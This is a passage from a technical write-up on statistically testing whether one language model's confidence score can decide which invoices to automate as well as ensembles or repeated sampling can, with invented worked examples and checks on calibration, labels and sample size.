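- upper 95% limit: d + 1.645 × standard error

The single model passes if this upper limit is below the margin and the model's error rate meets the target. It has to pass when compared with repeated samples and when compared with several models.

The interval applies to two gates with fixed thresholds. Another calibration sample might have produced different thresholds, so the company should also resample its calibration invoices at random several hundred times and choose the thresholds again each time. Resampling whole suppliers instead of single invoices accounts for errors that tend to occur together within a supplier.

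### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company tests 10,000 invoices. It also pays the highest-scoring invoices on the same day, before anyone could stop a mistaken payment, so it sets a stricter error limit of 0.5% for them. The table leaves out repeated sampling to keep the example short.

| | One large model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices automated | 7,000 | 7,100 |
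| Errors among them | 50 (0.71%) | 45 (0.63%) |
| Upper 95% limit, target 1% | 0.90% | 0.81% |
| Invoices paid the same day | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors among them | 30 (1.00%) | 6 (0.20%) |
| Upper 95% limit, target 0.5% | 1.36% | 0.39% |

Both gates automate the same 6,700 invoices. The several-model gate alone automates another 400, and the single-model gate alone another 300, so d is one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.26 points. The upper limit is 1.4 points, below the two-point margin. If the company had tested the gates on separate sets of 10,000 invoices, the upper limit would have been about 2.1 points, and the single model would have failed. Testing both gates on the same invoices reduces the standard error because most invoices are easy for both gates or hard for both.

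The single model therefore passes the tests for average coverage and overall error rate. But it fails on the invoices paid the same day, where its error rate is twice the limit and higher than on its less confident answers. The cause could be a misreading that the model makes consistently and with full confidence, such as the one in the German totals.

The company may be able to fix the failure by adding a second model instead of running five models on everything. Suppose the second model costs one cent per invoice and disagrees with 24 of the 30 confident errors and 60 of the 2,970 correct answers. Reading all 3,000 invoices again costs $30, and reviewing the 84 disagreements costs $210, including the cost of errors that the clerks miss. Automating those 24 errors would have cost $1,200, so the second model saves a net $960. Six errors would remain among the other 2,916 invoices, or 0.2%.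 The company would have to confirm these results on new invoices, since it chose to add the second model after seeing the test results.

### Checks that could overturn a pass

#### Added information

Two gates can automate equally many invoices and still make different errors, so combining their signals might beat either one. The direct test of sufficiency is whether disagreement helps to predict correctness once the single model's score is known. The company fits two predictors on labelled answers, one using only the score and one using the score and the disagreement, then compares them on answers that neither has seen:

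gain = average of [ln p(outcome | score, disagreement) − ln p(outcome | score)]

With good predictors and enough data, the gain approaches the conditional mutual information, which was 0.037 nats in the earlier example of 1,000 invoices. The company can compute the difference for each answer and put a confidence interval around the average.

The logistic regression that Phillips and colleagues used to combine two scores is a useful starting point, but two changes would make it a fairer test. First, the predictor that uses only the confidence score needs a flexible curve. If the curve is too stiff, disagreement between models may appear useful only because it corrects the poor fit. Second, the predictor that also uses disagreement should let the effect of disagreement vary with the confidence score, because a second model may help mostly with the most confident answers.

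The company can also run a shuffling test, in which it pairs answers with nearly equal scores, randomly swaps the disagreement values within each pair and recomputes the gain. If the real values produce no larger gain than the shuffled ones, the test gives no evidence that disagreement adds information.

#### The most confident answers

Errors are rare among the highest-scoring answers, so an ordinary test set may contain too few of these answers to measure their error rate. Testing for an error rate below 0.5% requires at least 598 confident answers without an error. The company should sample this group separately and check every sampled answer, including those on which all the models agree, because checking only disagreements would miss the errors that the models share.

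Some refinements cannot catch an error that all of a model's samples share. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) describes an adjustment that raises a model's uncertainty when its groups of answers look fragile. In the paper's example, nine of ten samples name Sydney as Australia's capital and one names Canberra. The adjustment raises the uncertainty from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system withholds the wrong answer. But the adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, u/(1 − u), which are zero when all the samples form one group. The uncertainty then stays at zero even if the shared answer is wrong.

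#### Later dates, new inputs and model updates

A random split puts invoices from the same suppliers and months into every set, which makes the test too easy. The company should take its test invoices from later months than its calibration invoices and keep some suppliers out of the calibration set. When it replaces a model, it should compare the options again, because the new model may affect one option more than the others.

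It also can't rely on labels from ordinary reviews. Zhang and colleagues note that cases selected for review may differ statistically from future cases, and that updating a model can invalidate an earlier calibration. Their system learns from each review and recalibrates with weights that account for how it selected the cases. It needed 25% to 81% fewer reviews than the methods they compared it with. But its guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source and on reviewers always being right. The guarantee also covers the combined error rate of automated and reviewed decisions, so the rate among automated answers can be higher.

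#### Independent labels

None of the models being compared should produce the labels, because a model's labels would tend to favour the option that includes that model.

Similarity software can also distort labels. Karimi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its sentence encoding is close enough to that of a reference answer, so their bound on the error rate applies to those automatic labels. Contradictory answers can have very similar encodings, so an answer with a wrong date or amount could be labeled correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model judge whether longer answers matched the reference, but they also give a way to calibrate the judge's cutoff against a small set of hand-made labels.

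#### Question difficulty

The company can include the earlier check for question difficulty in the test for added information. It adds scan quality, format and language to both predictors and sees whether the gain disappears. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that a larger model helps most on questions of medium difficulty, since both models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. The predictors should therefore be able to fit a curve that rises and then falls as difficulty increases.

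### Reading the result

The company should write down what each result would mean before it opens the test set.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The coverage loss is below the margin at its upper limit, all error limits hold, and the gain from disagreement is worth less than its cost even at its upper limit | one model |
| At the same error limits, the coverage loss is above the margin even at its lower limit | the option that beat the single model |
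| Coverage is similar, but disagreement catches confident errors worth more than the extra calls and reviews | one model, with a second model checking its most confident answers |
| Repeated samples match several models and both beat the single model | repeated samples from one model |
| The interval for the coverage loss includes the margin | inconclusive |
| There are too few confident answers to test their error limit | inconclusive |
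| No option meets the error limits at a useful coverage | full review for now, with the question of one model or several still open |

If several models outperform a single model, their vote may give better answers, or their disagreement may be better at revealing bad ones. The company can separate these effects by using the ensemble's disagreement score to judge the single model's answers. If the advantage disappears, the ensemble helped mainly by giving better answers, and a more accurate single model might replace it.

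A pass also applies only to the models, prices and kinds of invoice tested. If the large model's price doubled, the company would have to double the budget to keep it in the comparison. The alternatives could then use twice as many samples, so the company would have to repeat the test.

### Why a small null result is not enough

Suppose the company tests only 200 invoices and both gates automate the same number. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but it would probably also find none if several models had a real advantage of two percentage points. If the gates make different decisions on 7% of invoices, as in the worked example, the standard error is 1.9 points and the upper limit on the coverage loss is 3.1 points. This limit is above the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

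If the gates differed on the same share of decisions and had equal coverage, the company would need about 1,080 invoices for the single model to have an 80% chance of passing. If the single model's coverage were one point lower, the company would need about 4,300. The company should calculate the sample size before the test, using a small pilot to estimate how often the gates differ.

Estimates of how often confident answers are wrong need even more caution. If the company checks 200 confident answers and finds no errors, the upper limit on their error rate is still 1.5%, three times the limit in the example. A sample of this size is also too small for the test for added information. At an error rate of 1%, it would contain about two errors, and disagreement on both, one or neither could easily be due to chance.

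Small samples can also produce gains that disappear with more data. Pishehvar and colleagues found that a combined score predicted when a larger model would help with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63 on 15 questions. On 100 questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.
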